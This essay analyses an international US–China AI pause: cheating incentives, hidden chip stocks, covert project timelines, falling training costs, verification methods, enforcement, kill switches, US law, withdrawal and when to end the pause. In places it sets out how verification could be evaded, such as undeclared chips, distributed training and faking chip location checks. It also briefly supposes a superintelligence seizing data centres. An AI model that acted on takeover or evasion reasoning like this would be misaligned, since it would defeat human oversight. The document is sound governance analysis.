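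If all that matters is who reaches expert-beating AI first, the concern is cheating by the leader, the United States. At full speed, it could get there in 18 months if it started cheating when the pause began, and in less time if it started later. Gan's formula then gives a last workable month of 22.8. Under this assumption, only American cheating would be worthwhile, though most discussions of a pause give more attention to Chinese cheating.

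Some of the gains from a pause depend on whether the first country to reach expert-beating AI can then end the danger from the other country's programme. In Gan's simulation, a 24-month mutual pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if it can. If it can't, the chance after the same pause is 79%.

When the game uses those simulated risks instead of the milder invented ones, a race is at first so dangerous that a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than restart. The rival knows this, so no amount of monitoring can deter it. The threat to race becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race survivable enough, and by month 10.4 the window has become too short. Fear of losing control of AI gives governments a reason to sign a pause, but it can also make them reluctant to enforce one by racing. Lowering the chance that an unrestrained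 takeoff ends in catastrophe from 75% to 25% doesn't solve the problem, because the pause is then worth so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 with half-price monitoring.

Other assumptions hardly change the date. For example, doubling the time AI takes to get from Automated Coder to outperforming experts, from 18 to 36 months, moves the date only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

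### What a forecaster can take from the model

The last workable month is the point after which two calculating governments with fixed payoffs would no longer both pay for enough monitoring. Gan describes it as "not an estimated treaty lifetime". The governments might fail to cooperate well before then, because racing remains an equilibrium throughout. If each expects the other to cheat, each does better by cheating too, whatever the level of monitoring. An agreement could also outlast that month if governments valued it for reasons the game leaves out, such as the prospect of cooperating again at later reviews.

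The model also omits the usual ways agreements have ended. Its governments never change leaders or decide that the terms are unfair. Every finding is true and public, so nobody mistakes an obstructed inspection for a secret programme, as American officials did in Iraq. The countries also build chips at a fixed rate, although a government considering cheating might build them faster.

For these reasons, a forecaster can't turn 18.9 months into a survival probability. The model gives a firmer basis for expecting the risk from cheating to rise as chips accumulate, unless monitoring improves at least as fast.

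Compute growth and the cost of monitoring affect Gan's date more than the other inputs tested in the paper's supplement, and forecasters could observe both during a pause. If computing power doubled every six months while inspection arrangements stayed the same, forecasters should expect the agreement to become less stable, even if both countries had always complied.

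## Could a secret project or cheaper training defeat a pause?

Superintelligence could arrive while a pause was still formally in force. A government might build it in secret with chips it had kept out of the agreement, or training might come to need so little computing power that people nobody monitors could do it. One Plan A author puts the risk from secret government projects at about 20% over the first ten years. The second risk depends on how fast algorithms and chips improve. At recent rates of improvement, a training run that now fills a large data centre would need a thousandth of the electricity in about five years, though a pause would probably slow that progress.

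### How many chips could a government hide?

Two figures from the AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects seem to conflict. Astral Codex Ten reports that 1.5% of existing chips might escape tracing, but the team's median estimate is that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. The Plan A author who gives that estimate thinks an American project could divert about as much, though the team has studied that case less closely.

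The 1.5% covers every chip governments might fail to find, whoever holds it, while the 0.5% is the share one government could gather for one project. The figures are consistent if China could obtain about a third of the missing chips. Alexander also applies the 1.5% to China's chips alone, which implies a much smaller project. If China has 8% of the world's computing power, as Plan A assumes before the deal, then 1.5% of China's share is 0.12% of the world total.

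Diverting 0.5% of the world's computing power would mean hiding about 6% of China's. That share would be at least 8.5% if the United States has 16 times as much computing power as China, the ratio given in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

Tracing 98.5% of chips may be harder than the AI Futures Project expects. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that researchers can link 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. They could probably trace much of the rest, leaving around a million (5%) untraced. Governments would have to reduce that to about 300,000 to reach 98.5%, though they should do better than outside researchers because they can demand sales records. The million is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, since one project is unlikely to collect every missing chip. According to the paper, hiding a facility as powerful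 as 100,000 H100s would be difficult but may be possible.

Many chips in China are already missing from American records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China. Chinese officials may well know where most of these chips are, so an honest declaration could include them, but American inspectors would have trouble telling whether it did.

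Inspectors can also look for a hidden project's electricity use, but this becomes less effective each year as chips grow more efficient. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. A hidden project with 500,000 H100s would therefore draw 650 megawatts, about the output of a good-sized power station. If the trend holds, chips made six years after the H100 could do the same work on about 40 megawatts. Roughly 500 data centres worldwide already have a capacity above 10 megawatts, so a 40-megawatt facility wouldn't stand out by its electricity use alone.

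### How long would a hidden project take?

In Plan A's branch about a covert Chinese project, China hides the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, when the world has the equivalent of 200 million at the start of 2029. One reader worked out that the project would not reach superintelligence until around 2044, and asked why it would take so long when an open race would have reached it about a year after the pause began. A Plan A author replied that computing power is a key driver of progress and the hidden project would have far less of it.

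A rough calculation supports the reply. About half of the 200 million would go to AI research, so the hidden project would have 1/200 as much computing power as the open race. If quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles its pace, as Gan assumes, the project would take about 14 years (√200) to do what the open race would do in one.

The same method gives very different times for the other estimates of hidden compute:

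| What the project hides | H100-equivalents | Years to do one year of open work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% of China's compute | 240,000 | 20 |
| The amount in Plan A's scenario | 500,000 | 14 |
| 0.5% of world compute | 1 million | 10 |
| 1.5% of world compute | 3 million | 6 |

Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects hidden compute to take more than a decade to become decisive. That estimate fits the first two rows and barely fits the third, but it doesn't fit the last row, in which one project gets every missing chip.

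These times could easily be too long. In a race, several companies duplicate each other's work, and the leader has only part of the world's research compute. If the leader could do the year's work with a quarter of it, every time in the table would halve. The hidden project could also learn from published research. But one critic of Plan A believes AI chips mostly fail after about five years of use. If so, a project that couldn't replace them would slow down long before 2044.

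Whether a hidden project could overtake the open ones depends on what the open ones are allowed to do. Rodriguez and Cox report that a project running on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open projects in Plan A, which get more computing power every year. Under a complete halt, the open projects would make no progress, so the hidden one would eventually pass them.

But growth in the world's computing power makes the inspectors' job harder. In a world with 200 million H100-equivalents, they have to account for 99.5% of them to rule out a hidden stock of one million. If the total grew a hundredfold, they would have to account for 99.995%.

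### What does the 20% estimate cover?

The 20% is one Plan A author's overall estimate for the first ten years of the deal. It includes secret projects that overtake the open ones and those on course to, which would force the other parties to respond. The same author cites a colleague's estimate of about a 50% risk of decline over that period. In this author's view, outcomes after a decline would be about 1.3 times better, but decline is still the bigger danger because it is much more likely.

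An estimate of 20% seems high if a typical hidden project needs more than ten years. Part of it presumably comes from the chance that a government hides far more than the median or finds faster methods. The author also says that the chance that either country attempts a significant project may be low. If that chance were 40%, the 20% estimate would require half of all attempts to overtake the deal or be on course to do so.

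A 20% risk over ten years averages about 2.2% a year. More of it should fall towards the end of the decade, because a hidden project needs time to make progress. In a longer pause, the annual risk might keep rising unless detection improved. Plan A expects detection to improve. In its scenario, lie detectors and better monitoring of data centres have made governments very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists.

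The 20% risk of a dangerous secret project and the 48% risk of decline can overlap, because discovering a secret project could itself end the deal, so a forecaster can't just add them. If they never overlapped, the agreement would have a 32% chance of avoiding both for ten years. The chance would be 42% if the risks were independent, and 52% if every dangerous secret project also counted as a decline.

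The critic who wanted to dismantle the chip industry is less worried about secret projects, because in a world frightened enough to do that, both governments might be too afraid of AI to cheat. The critic also gives a better than 70% chance that spies would uncover a covert project, and thinks other countries would probably then bomb it. But the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for well over a decade, which is a reason to doubt that spies would succeed. Uncovering a project also helps only if the other side still has time to respond.

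A Plan A author replied with a scenario set in 2040, after governments have dismantled the AI industry. Talks on restarting it have dragged on for years. A hidden project has improved its algorithms by a factor of ten or a hundred since 2030 and is a few years from automating AI research. The critic thought that even a superintelligence would struggle to take over such a world, because it would have to build robots and chip factories in plain view. Under Plan A, it could instead try to seize the huge data centres and robot workforce that already existed.

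That may be a good argument about which plan is safer, but it has little bearing on when superintelligence arrives. A forecaster would count the hidden system as an arrival even if bombers destroyed it a month later.

### When would training become too cheap to monitor?

A pause could also fail without any government cheating. As training gets cheaper, more people can afford it, including people in countries that never joined the agreement. Alexander warns that once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, countries that don't trust each other can no longer make a deal, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. He thinks this is a reason to finish the work the pause is meant for before "a few decades are up".

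Two kinds of progress reduce the cost. Algorithmic progress reduces the number of operations that a given capability takes, and hardware progress lets chips perform more operations for the same electricity or money. The gains multiply. If algorithms cut the operations needed by a factor *a* each year, and chips do *h* times as much work per watt, the time until a run needs only 1/*F* of its original electricity is

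*T* = ln(*F*)/(ln *a* + ln *h*)

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012, with an uncertainty range of five to fourteen months. An eight-month halving time makes *a* about 2.8. The data end in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training, so today's rate may differ. For hardware, work per watt improves 1.6-fold a year, so *h* is 1.6. Together, the two rates cut the electricity needed for a fixed capability about 4.5-fold a year.

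A frontier training run could plausibly occupy 100,000 H100s and draw 130 megawatts. In comments to investors that leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss just made the case for export controls*. The table shows how long it would take before somebody could do the same 100,000-H100 run, in the same number of months, on 130 kilowatts, which is what 100 H100s draw today.

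| What happens to progress | Years until the run fits |
|---|---|
| Both rates continue | 4.6 |
| Algorithmic progress runs at half speed | 7.0 |
| Both run at half speed | 9.2 |
| Hardware progress stops | 6.6 |
| Algorithmic progress stops | 14.7 |

Halving both rates doubles the time. The size of the original run matters much less, because at full speed each extra factor of ten adds only a year and a half. A run a thousand times larger, perhaps closer to what superintelligence would need, would fit on the small cluster after 9.2 years at full speed or 18.3 years at half speed. Alexander therefore seems to assume a large original run, slow progress, or both in estimating a "few decades".

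Algorithmic progress would probably slow during a pause, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments and would have less computing power for them. Many improvements also work only on large models. A participant in the Plan A discussion estimated that these account for about 90% of algorithmic progress. If only a tenth of that progress helped small clusters, the thousandfold reduction would take 12 years instead of 4.6.

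But scarcity can also push researchers to be more efficient. 80,000 Hours describes DeepSeek's breakthrough model as revolutionary for getting more out of fewer chips, and a ban on large runs would give every AI researcher a similar incentive. A secret run also may not need to fit in one place. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that developers are having growing success with training spread over many smaller clusters, which makes undeclared clusters harder for inspectors to find.

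A limit set in computing power protects against better chips but not against better algorithms. The Scher draft lets people keep the equivalent of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, and a newer chip uses up more of that allowance. To fit the 100,000-chip run under the limit, better algorithms alone would have to cut the computing power it needs 6,250-fold, which would take 8.4 years at the recent rate of progress and 16.8 at half that rate. A halt meant to last decades would therefore have to lower the allowance or restrict research, as Scher and colleagues propose, although a ban on research is much harder to verify than a limit on chips.

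One participant proposed banning research into more efficient chips, partly because decades of better hardware would make the eventual race much faster. Going by the table, this ban alone would gain about two years. Stopping algorithmic progress would gain ten years, but Alexander thinks that halting technical progress entirely could require measures that look authoritarian, or a general economic slowdown.

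### Should researchers publish their work during a pause?

The AI Futures Project wants companies to make all their AI research public during the deal. Outside experts could then check whether new systems were safe, and governments could monitor each other's companies. Publication would also help anyone running a secret project. One Plan A author has estimated how much it would help, comparing full publication with two stricter policies.

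| Policy | Algorithms and data that leak | Model weights that leak | Total progress that leaks | Safety-relevant information that outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies publish nearly all research | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Isolated auditors release filtered reports | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Isolated auditors release almost nothing | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

The totals assume that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data, and half from larger training runs, whose benefits are stored in the weights. For full publication, that gives 0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 10%, or about 38%. (The author labels the first column as the share "defended", but the totals work only if it is the share that leaks.)

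The amount leaked depends as much on algorithms' share of progress, assumed here to be half, as on the publication policy. If 20% of progress came from algorithms, full publication would leak 21% of the total, less than the filtered reports leak in the table. This is a large part of why Plan A would have companies improve AI mainly with more chips, which governments can guard. If 80% came from algorithms, full publication would leak 56%. Publication is therefore a poor fit for the rival proposal to freeze the chip supply and let algorithms advance, though the freeze would have the advantage of avoiding a compute overhang.

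A critic in the online discussion thought that publication could defeat the plan. If researchers remain free to share ideas, the critic argued, somebody will probably discover and publish a learning algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Tens of thousands of groups might then be able to train superintelligence from scratch, and limits on giant data centres would not stop them. The critic quoted an AI safety researcher who expects the next big advance to come from people playing with small models and posting their results.

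The critic wanted security clearances for advanced AI research and criminal penalties for spreading it. Chinese officials would be constantly present in American labs, and American officials in Chinese ones. The United States has long kept military radar and nuclear weapons research secret in a similar way. Secrecy would slow the field because most of its advances have built on work that others shared freely. The main example was the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design that OpenAI and Anthropic built their success on.

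Plan A tries to slow algorithmic research. Companies would have less reason to look for better algorithms if competitors could copy them at once, and regulators could ban the dangerous ones. Another participant doubted that the loss of secrecy would discourage companies much, because the first to use a discovery would still have an advantage. One of its co-authors has since conceded on a podcast that slowing the research would depend mostly on regulation. Publication would also let people use new techniques to improve models they have already downloaded, which better security can't prevent.

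A Plan A author objected to restricting what researchers can say, both for the usual reasons for protecting speech and because it would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and the companies' safety claims. The author was still open to a stricter version if governments had the will for it and could limit the harm.

Another participant pointed out that secrecy wouldn't keep a dangerous algorithm from the US and Chinese governments, the two most able to exploit it, because they would have officials in each other's labs. Each could then secretly run many superintelligent systems. The agreement would hold only if both were so afraid of AI that they refused to do this even when they expected the other to cheat, which is a much stronger commitment than signing a deal they can verify.

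The critic largely accepted this, and put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95% even if only the two governments had the algorithm. The case for secrecy was that it would delay the discovery. So both sides think a pause would be at serious risk of failing once such an algorithm exists. They disagree mainly about how likely the algorithm is and how much secrecy would delay its discovery.

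One reply to a similar worry about Plan A noted that sudden improvements that work with far less computing power than frontier models use seem to have been rare. It added that the danger would be greater if a pause led people to search harder for them. A long freeze on chips might do that, since better algorithms would be the main way left to make progress.

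## Who would verify and enforce a pause, and how could a state leave it?

Governments could begin verifying a pause with tools they already have, mainly inspectors, sales records and satellites. Devices that show what a chip is computing without exposing secrets need more development, and nobody has a reliable way to find a small group doing banned research. Enforcing a pause is even harder than verifying it, because the United States and China together could probably make most other countries comply, but neither could easily force the other to.

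### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

Verification starts with chips because, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out, they are much easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Scher and colleagues would register the biggest clusters first, since those could break the training limit soonest. The table shows their schedule, along with the time each cluster would need to perform 10²⁴ operations at full speed. (Real training runs manage perhaps half that speed.)

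| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to reach the limit | Deadline for registering |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

For all but the largest clusters, the deadline falls at about the time the owner could finish a banned run.

Satellites can spot sites with more than 10,000 H100s by their electrical substations and waste heat. For smaller clusters, governments would rely more on sales records, undercover purchases and payments to owners who hand in their chips. They could also buy broken chips, so that nobody could repair them for a secret project.

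Outside researchers already use some of these methods. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares company announcements with satellite images of two sites, a data center in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis. The announcements didn't always match the construction. Satellite images can expose a false claim about a building, but inspectors have to go inside to count the chips.

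They could start doing that immediately, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and leave cameras behind to check that the chips aren't moved. A chip could also prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world, because a quick reply means it must be near the server that sent the signal. But a government that extracted the chip's secret key could fake the replies.

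The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes a draft treaty with stricter deadlines, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It would give countries 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. They would then have to update their chip registers at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

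### Checking what the chips compute

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to tell permitted work from banned training. Each data centre could keep a record of everything its chips do. Inspectors would check samples of the record, and the operator would show that any unrecorded chip time was too little for a banned training run.

With a limit as low as 10²⁴ operations, the record would have to be almost perfect. A site with 100,000 H100s could exceed the limit using 0.4% of its capacity for a month, or 0.03% for a year.

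Inspectors could check a sampled job by running it again and comparing the results. The engineering firm Amodo is still building a pilot system for this, which it describes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The inspectors would need a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak their secrets, and none exists.

Limiting the connections between chips might be simpler. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out little more than text. Inspectors could slow the links between groups of, say, 128 chips and leave the links within each group fast. This would probably take only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code.

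Engineers could also attach a tamper-resistant processor to each chip to check the chip's memory against the job its owner declared. The *Mechanisms* survey estimates that one version would work with existing chips and take less than two years to design and test. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and concludes that governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

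Until these tools are ready, governments could switch off any chips that inspectors can't check, as the draft agreement in *If Anyone Builds It* would require. That would work from the first day, but people would lose AI services they depend on, and companies would have another reason to lobby against the agreement in what are probably its riskiest years.

### Has banned research stopped?

A pause that also restricts research needs different verification methods, because a researcher can work on algorithms with very little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 methods. Some are for finding secret projects, and others are for monitoring known AI companies and the jobs their chips run. A few are meant to stop dangerous models and techniques from spreading.

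Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop. The Scher draft lets anyone keep up to 16 outside monitored facilities, so a small team could do a lot of banned research on chips it owned legally.

However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and a team trying to build a better model would eventually need a big cluster. Inspectors could review the code for training runs on those clusters and look for methods that nobody knew before the ban. This would catch a secret team when it tried to use its discovery, unless the team also had a secret data centre.

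Inspectors could also watch the researchers. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research, and guesses that a criminal ban would cut total research effort to 1–10% of its previous level. Rewards could encourage any remaining researchers to report each other. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects as a result of their reports, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

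These methods become much weaker once AI systems can do the research themselves. A government could then run copies of a model in a hidden data centre and wouldn't have to recruit many experts, whose colleagues or families might report the work. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for this reason.

| What inspectors want to know | Methods available now | Methods that need development |
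|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Declarations, sales records, satellites | Secure location checks by the chips themselves |
| Whether chips have left a data centre | Inspectors and cameras | Seals that a determined government can't defeat |
| What the chips compute | Reading company records, switching chips off | Private re-running of jobs, secure processors |
| Whether research has stopped | Whistleblowers, interviews, spies | Private automated code review, reliable lie detection |

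### Who sends the inspectors?

*If Anyone Builds It* would create an international agency with a 15-seat council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats, and other countries would elect the remaining ten. A simple majority could order a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site. Scher and colleagues would instead put the United States and China in charge, with room to add others later, and require the whole council to agree to an inspection.

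Under that second rule, either power could veto an inspection of its own territory. The majority rule avoids this, but it would let the same council tighten the limits on training over the objections of Washington and Beijing. A country overruled in this way might well leave. Both drafts let the accused country reject individual inspectors and give it 24 hours to open the site. Officials could search anyone leaving in the meantime.

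Neither power would rely entirely on an international body. Scher and colleagues expect each to run its own verification, using its spies and satellites, and would have the shared technical body pass on everything it learned. Plan A has no global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Astral Codex Ten says the United States and China would send auditors to each other's licensed data centres, and both would watch the chip factories.

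*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) goes further and proposes putting the rival state's inspectors inside AI companies. They would work alongside employees and could read, but not change, the companies' messages, code and computing records. Companies already log most of this for their own purposes, so inspectors could enforce detailed rules, such as a limit on how long AI agents may work on their own, without waiting for new technology.

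This is probably the quickest way to verify what known companies are doing, but it would reveal a great deal. Choussat and Khoja reply that Chinese spies can steal American companies' secrets anyway, through insiders or cyberattacks. That may be true of many algorithms, but a government that tolerates some theft might still refuse to hand over everything, especially if the same companies do military work. American methods that Chinese inspectors took home would also help China catch up sooner if it later cheated.

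Inspectors inside companies also can't see projects that governments hide. Choussat and Khoja would look for these projects by comparing chip makers' production and sales records with the chips that companies declare, but that would do little about chips that smugglers have already moved.

### What happens to a country that cheats?

Under the Scher draft, a country that suspects another of cheating first asks for an explanation. The accused must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If the answer isn't good enough, the council can call for an inspection. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions.

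A complaint and an inspection could take about a week. In that time, 100,000 H100 chips at full speed could perform 6 × 10²⁵ operations, about fifteen times as many as it took to train DeepSeek-R1. A week could be too slow if the cheater was already close to superintelligence, even though it is fast by diplomatic standards.

As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence could take what the draft calls "protective actions". These range from hacking a training run to seizing chips or bombing a data centre. Except in emergencies, a member would first try trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. An attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and couldn't annex territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the attack afterwards.

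The draft's precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither country had nuclear weapons. A promise not to retaliate would do little to restrain China if the United States bombed a Chinese data centre. The threat of force could help keep smaller countries from defying a pause, but it would do much less to keep the United States or China from leaving, which is the breakdown that matters most.

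Choussat and Khoja suggest milder measures that the two countries could use against each other. Either could cut off the other's supply of chips or chip-making equipment, or secretly corrupt its training runs. Threats to do so are more believable than threats of air strikes because carrying them out is less likely to start a war. The measures might also continue after an agreement collapsed, which would keep both countries from racing at full speed.

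### Introducing the agreement in stages

Scher and colleagues outline a way to reach their agreement in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on each other's critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips. They would then set up secure lines of communication, confidentially tell each other about their most powerful systems each year, and announce large training runs in advance. In the third stage, they would negotiate limits and test the methods for verifying them. The ban would take effect only in the fourth stage.

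The AI incident channel from the September 2026 summit is a small part of the second stage. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States also use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Neither commits anyone to a pause.

A staged agreement would probably last longer, because both sides would have practised the inspections before anything important depended on them. The 1958 nuclear test moratorium shows the danger of starting with the ban instead. But each stage takes time, and a government frightened by a disaster may want the ban at once.

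### Holding each other's data centres hostage

Because neither power could easily punish the other, some proposals would let each disable the other's chips. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes an arrangement in which countries hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them can halt development by withholding its key. Finke doesn't assume that this arrangement will be available.

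Scher and colleagues leave such measures out of their draft but list several options. A kill switch would let one country permanently shut down the other's clusters. Alternatively, chips could need a licence that several countries had to keep renewing, and would stop working if any of them refused. This seems safer in a crisis, because a government that had made a false accusation could still renew the licence. Both methods depend on hardware that the owner can't tamper with.

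Countries could also put their data centres where others can reach them. AI 2040's *Plan A* calls its version "mutually assured compute destruction". 80,000 Hours explains that if the deal collapsed, the chips each country had added since the deal began would be destroyed, for instance with kill switches that the rival controls. As another safeguard, Chinese data centres would be in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. Neither country could then leave with the computing power it had built up during the deal.

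Friedman objects that Canada and Mongolia are sovereign countries with their own interests, and that making data centres vulnerable doesn't necessarily make an agreement stable. For example, American troops might seize the Chinese chips in Canada instead of destroying them, or either government might attack first because it expected the other to.

But a first strike would be less tempting than with nuclear missiles. Destroying a rival's missiles can stop it from hitting back, but if the US destroyed China's data centres in Canada, China's army could still destroy the American ones in Mongolia. The attacker would gain only if it could protect its own sites, perhaps by hacking the rival's kill switches, or if it had more chips hidden elsewhere.

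Seizure is a bigger worry because the attacker gets to use the chips. An owner could guard against it by keeping its own kill switch, but then the rival might fear that the owner would move the chips home and disable only the rival's switch. A false alarm could also be disastrous, because by the late 2030s much of both economies would run on these data centres, and either government could wreck them over a misunderstanding.

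The threat is also out of proportion to most disputes, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A for having no procedure for them. Holding data centres hostage would probably make governments slower to leave the pause on purpose, but also make an accidental collapse much more damaging.

### What American law would require

An American president could begin a pause fairly quickly but would need Congress to make it last. Existing law lets the president negotiate with China and tighten export controls. Ordering American companies to stop training is much harder. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. AI companies would cite that ruling against any president who tried to halt their work by emergency order.

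Congress would have to outlaw training above the limit, set penalties, fund an agency to enforce the law, and give foreign inspectors a right of entry. The Senate could approve the agreement itself as a treaty, by a two-thirds vote, or both houses could pass it as ordinary legislation.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful precedent. The US Senate approved it in 1997, and the following year Congress passed a law that set criminal penalties and allowed search warrants when a site's owner refused entry. That law also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, although the convention doesn't let countries refuse short-notice inspections. Scher notes that no country has ever demanded a short-notice inspection, so this conflict hasn't been tested. An AI agreement with the same exception might fail the first time China asked to inspect a US military data centre.

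Courts would probably accept limits on large training runs more readily than a ban on research. In 2000, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Congress has restricted research before. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. In 1979 the government used that law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after similar information came out elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the secrecy rule was constitutional. Judges would also have to decide how far inspectors could search researchers' homes and computers, and what the government owed the owners of chips it seized.

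Senate approval wouldn't stop a later president from leaving the agreement. George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty and Trump left the INF Treaty without asking the Senate. In 2023, Congress passed a law that forbids a president to leave NATO without a two-thirds Senate vote or an act of Congress. Congress could pass a similar law for an AI pause, but no court has tested the NATO law.

A domestic ban on training would be harder to undo, because repealing it would take a vote in both houses. If Congress wrote the ban so that it didn't depend on the agreement, American companies would still have to obey it after a president withdrew. The president could enforce it weakly, but companies might hesitate to spend billions of dollars on training runs that the next administration could prosecute.

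Without such a law, the United States could leave an AI pause as it left the Paris climate agreement. Finke recounts that the country left, rejoined soon afterwards under a new president, and gave notice again four years later. The Paris Agreement survived because nearly every other country stayed, but an AI pause might not survive even one presidential term in which American companies were free to train without its limits.

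China's Communist Party could impose a pause with little resistance from courts or legislators. For the same reason, Chinese law would do little to stop the next leader from ending it.

### Leaving the agreement

The book's treaty has no end date, and the Scher draft contains almost identical terms. A country may withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording that also appears in several nuclear treaties. It must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Afterwards, the remaining members could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence.

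These terms might work for a small country, but the United States or China could announce that it was leaving and keep its chips. The notice period would then help only if inspectors stayed in the data centres, because a large cluster could exceed the limit within hours after they left.

Finke recommends four months' notice instead. Finke's concern is that a country outside the agreement could acquire enough chips to catch up and begin building a data centre for them. Members would need to be free to respond before the data centre was finished, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw altogether.

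A short notice period is less dangerous than it may sound, because the remaining country learns immediately that the agreement is ending. Four months is plenty if that country can restart its own training within one or two months, but not if restarting takes as long as resuming nuclear tests did after the test moratorium. A full year would also give diplomats more time to change the departing government's mind.

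Even without a withdrawal clause, international law lets a country leave a treaty after a fundamental change in circumstances, under narrow conditions. Finke thinks an outsider coming close to overtaking the members would probably count as such a change. Finke also warns that governments are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little freedom. Strict exit terms could therefore lead some governments to cheat secretly when they would otherwise have left openly.

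### When should the limits be lifted?

Governments also need a way to end a pause once it has achieved its purpose. None of the treaties Finke surveyed includes conditions for lifting its restrictions once it has succeeded. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for ending an AI pause, including a multi-year record of successful alignment research, a consensus that the methods work, and an internationally monitored project to build advanced AI.

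Each obvious test for when to end a pause has a weakness. A fixed date is easy to check, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race. A council of experts could judge safety more directly, but governments might disagree with it about which risks matter. If the test were a period without serious AI accidents, someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause an accident.

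Finke would postpone the question with a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

An expiry date might attract governments that would never sign an unlimited ban, but it makes the pause easier to end. New START expired this year without the United States or Russia having to withdraw from it. Suppose an AI agreement has the steady 6.5% yearly risk of failure from the Plan A estimate, and governments must also renew it after five, seven and nine years. If each renewal has a 90% chance of success (an invented figure), the chance of the agreement lasting ten years falls from 52% to 38%. Expiry dates could also reduce the risk of failure between renewals, because a dissatisfied government might wait for the next one instead of withdrawing.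 The yearly risk would have to fall to about 3.4%, roughly half, to offset the risk added by the renewals.

A government might want to end a pause early even if it was working. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) asks what timing would be best for people alive today, leaving future generations aside. He assumes that they have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 by curing ageing and disease. On those figures, launching it immediately is better for them than never launching it, unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%.

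The more useful comparison is between launching now and launching later. While people wait, some of them die of ordinary causes, but researchers also make AI safer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *g* the yearly rate at which research reduces the risk of catastrophe. In the simplest version of this model, waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk is above

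(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *g*)

The table works out what this means if the risk starts at 50%.

| Rate at which research reduces the risk | Launch when the risk falls to | Years of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | Already low enough | 0 |
| 5% a year | 32% | 8.7 |
| 20% a year | 11% | 7.7 |
| 100% a year | 2.4% | 3.0 |

(The rates are continuous, so a rate of 100% a year means a 63% fall over twelve months.) Waiting is pointless if research is very slow, and it need not be long if research is very fast.

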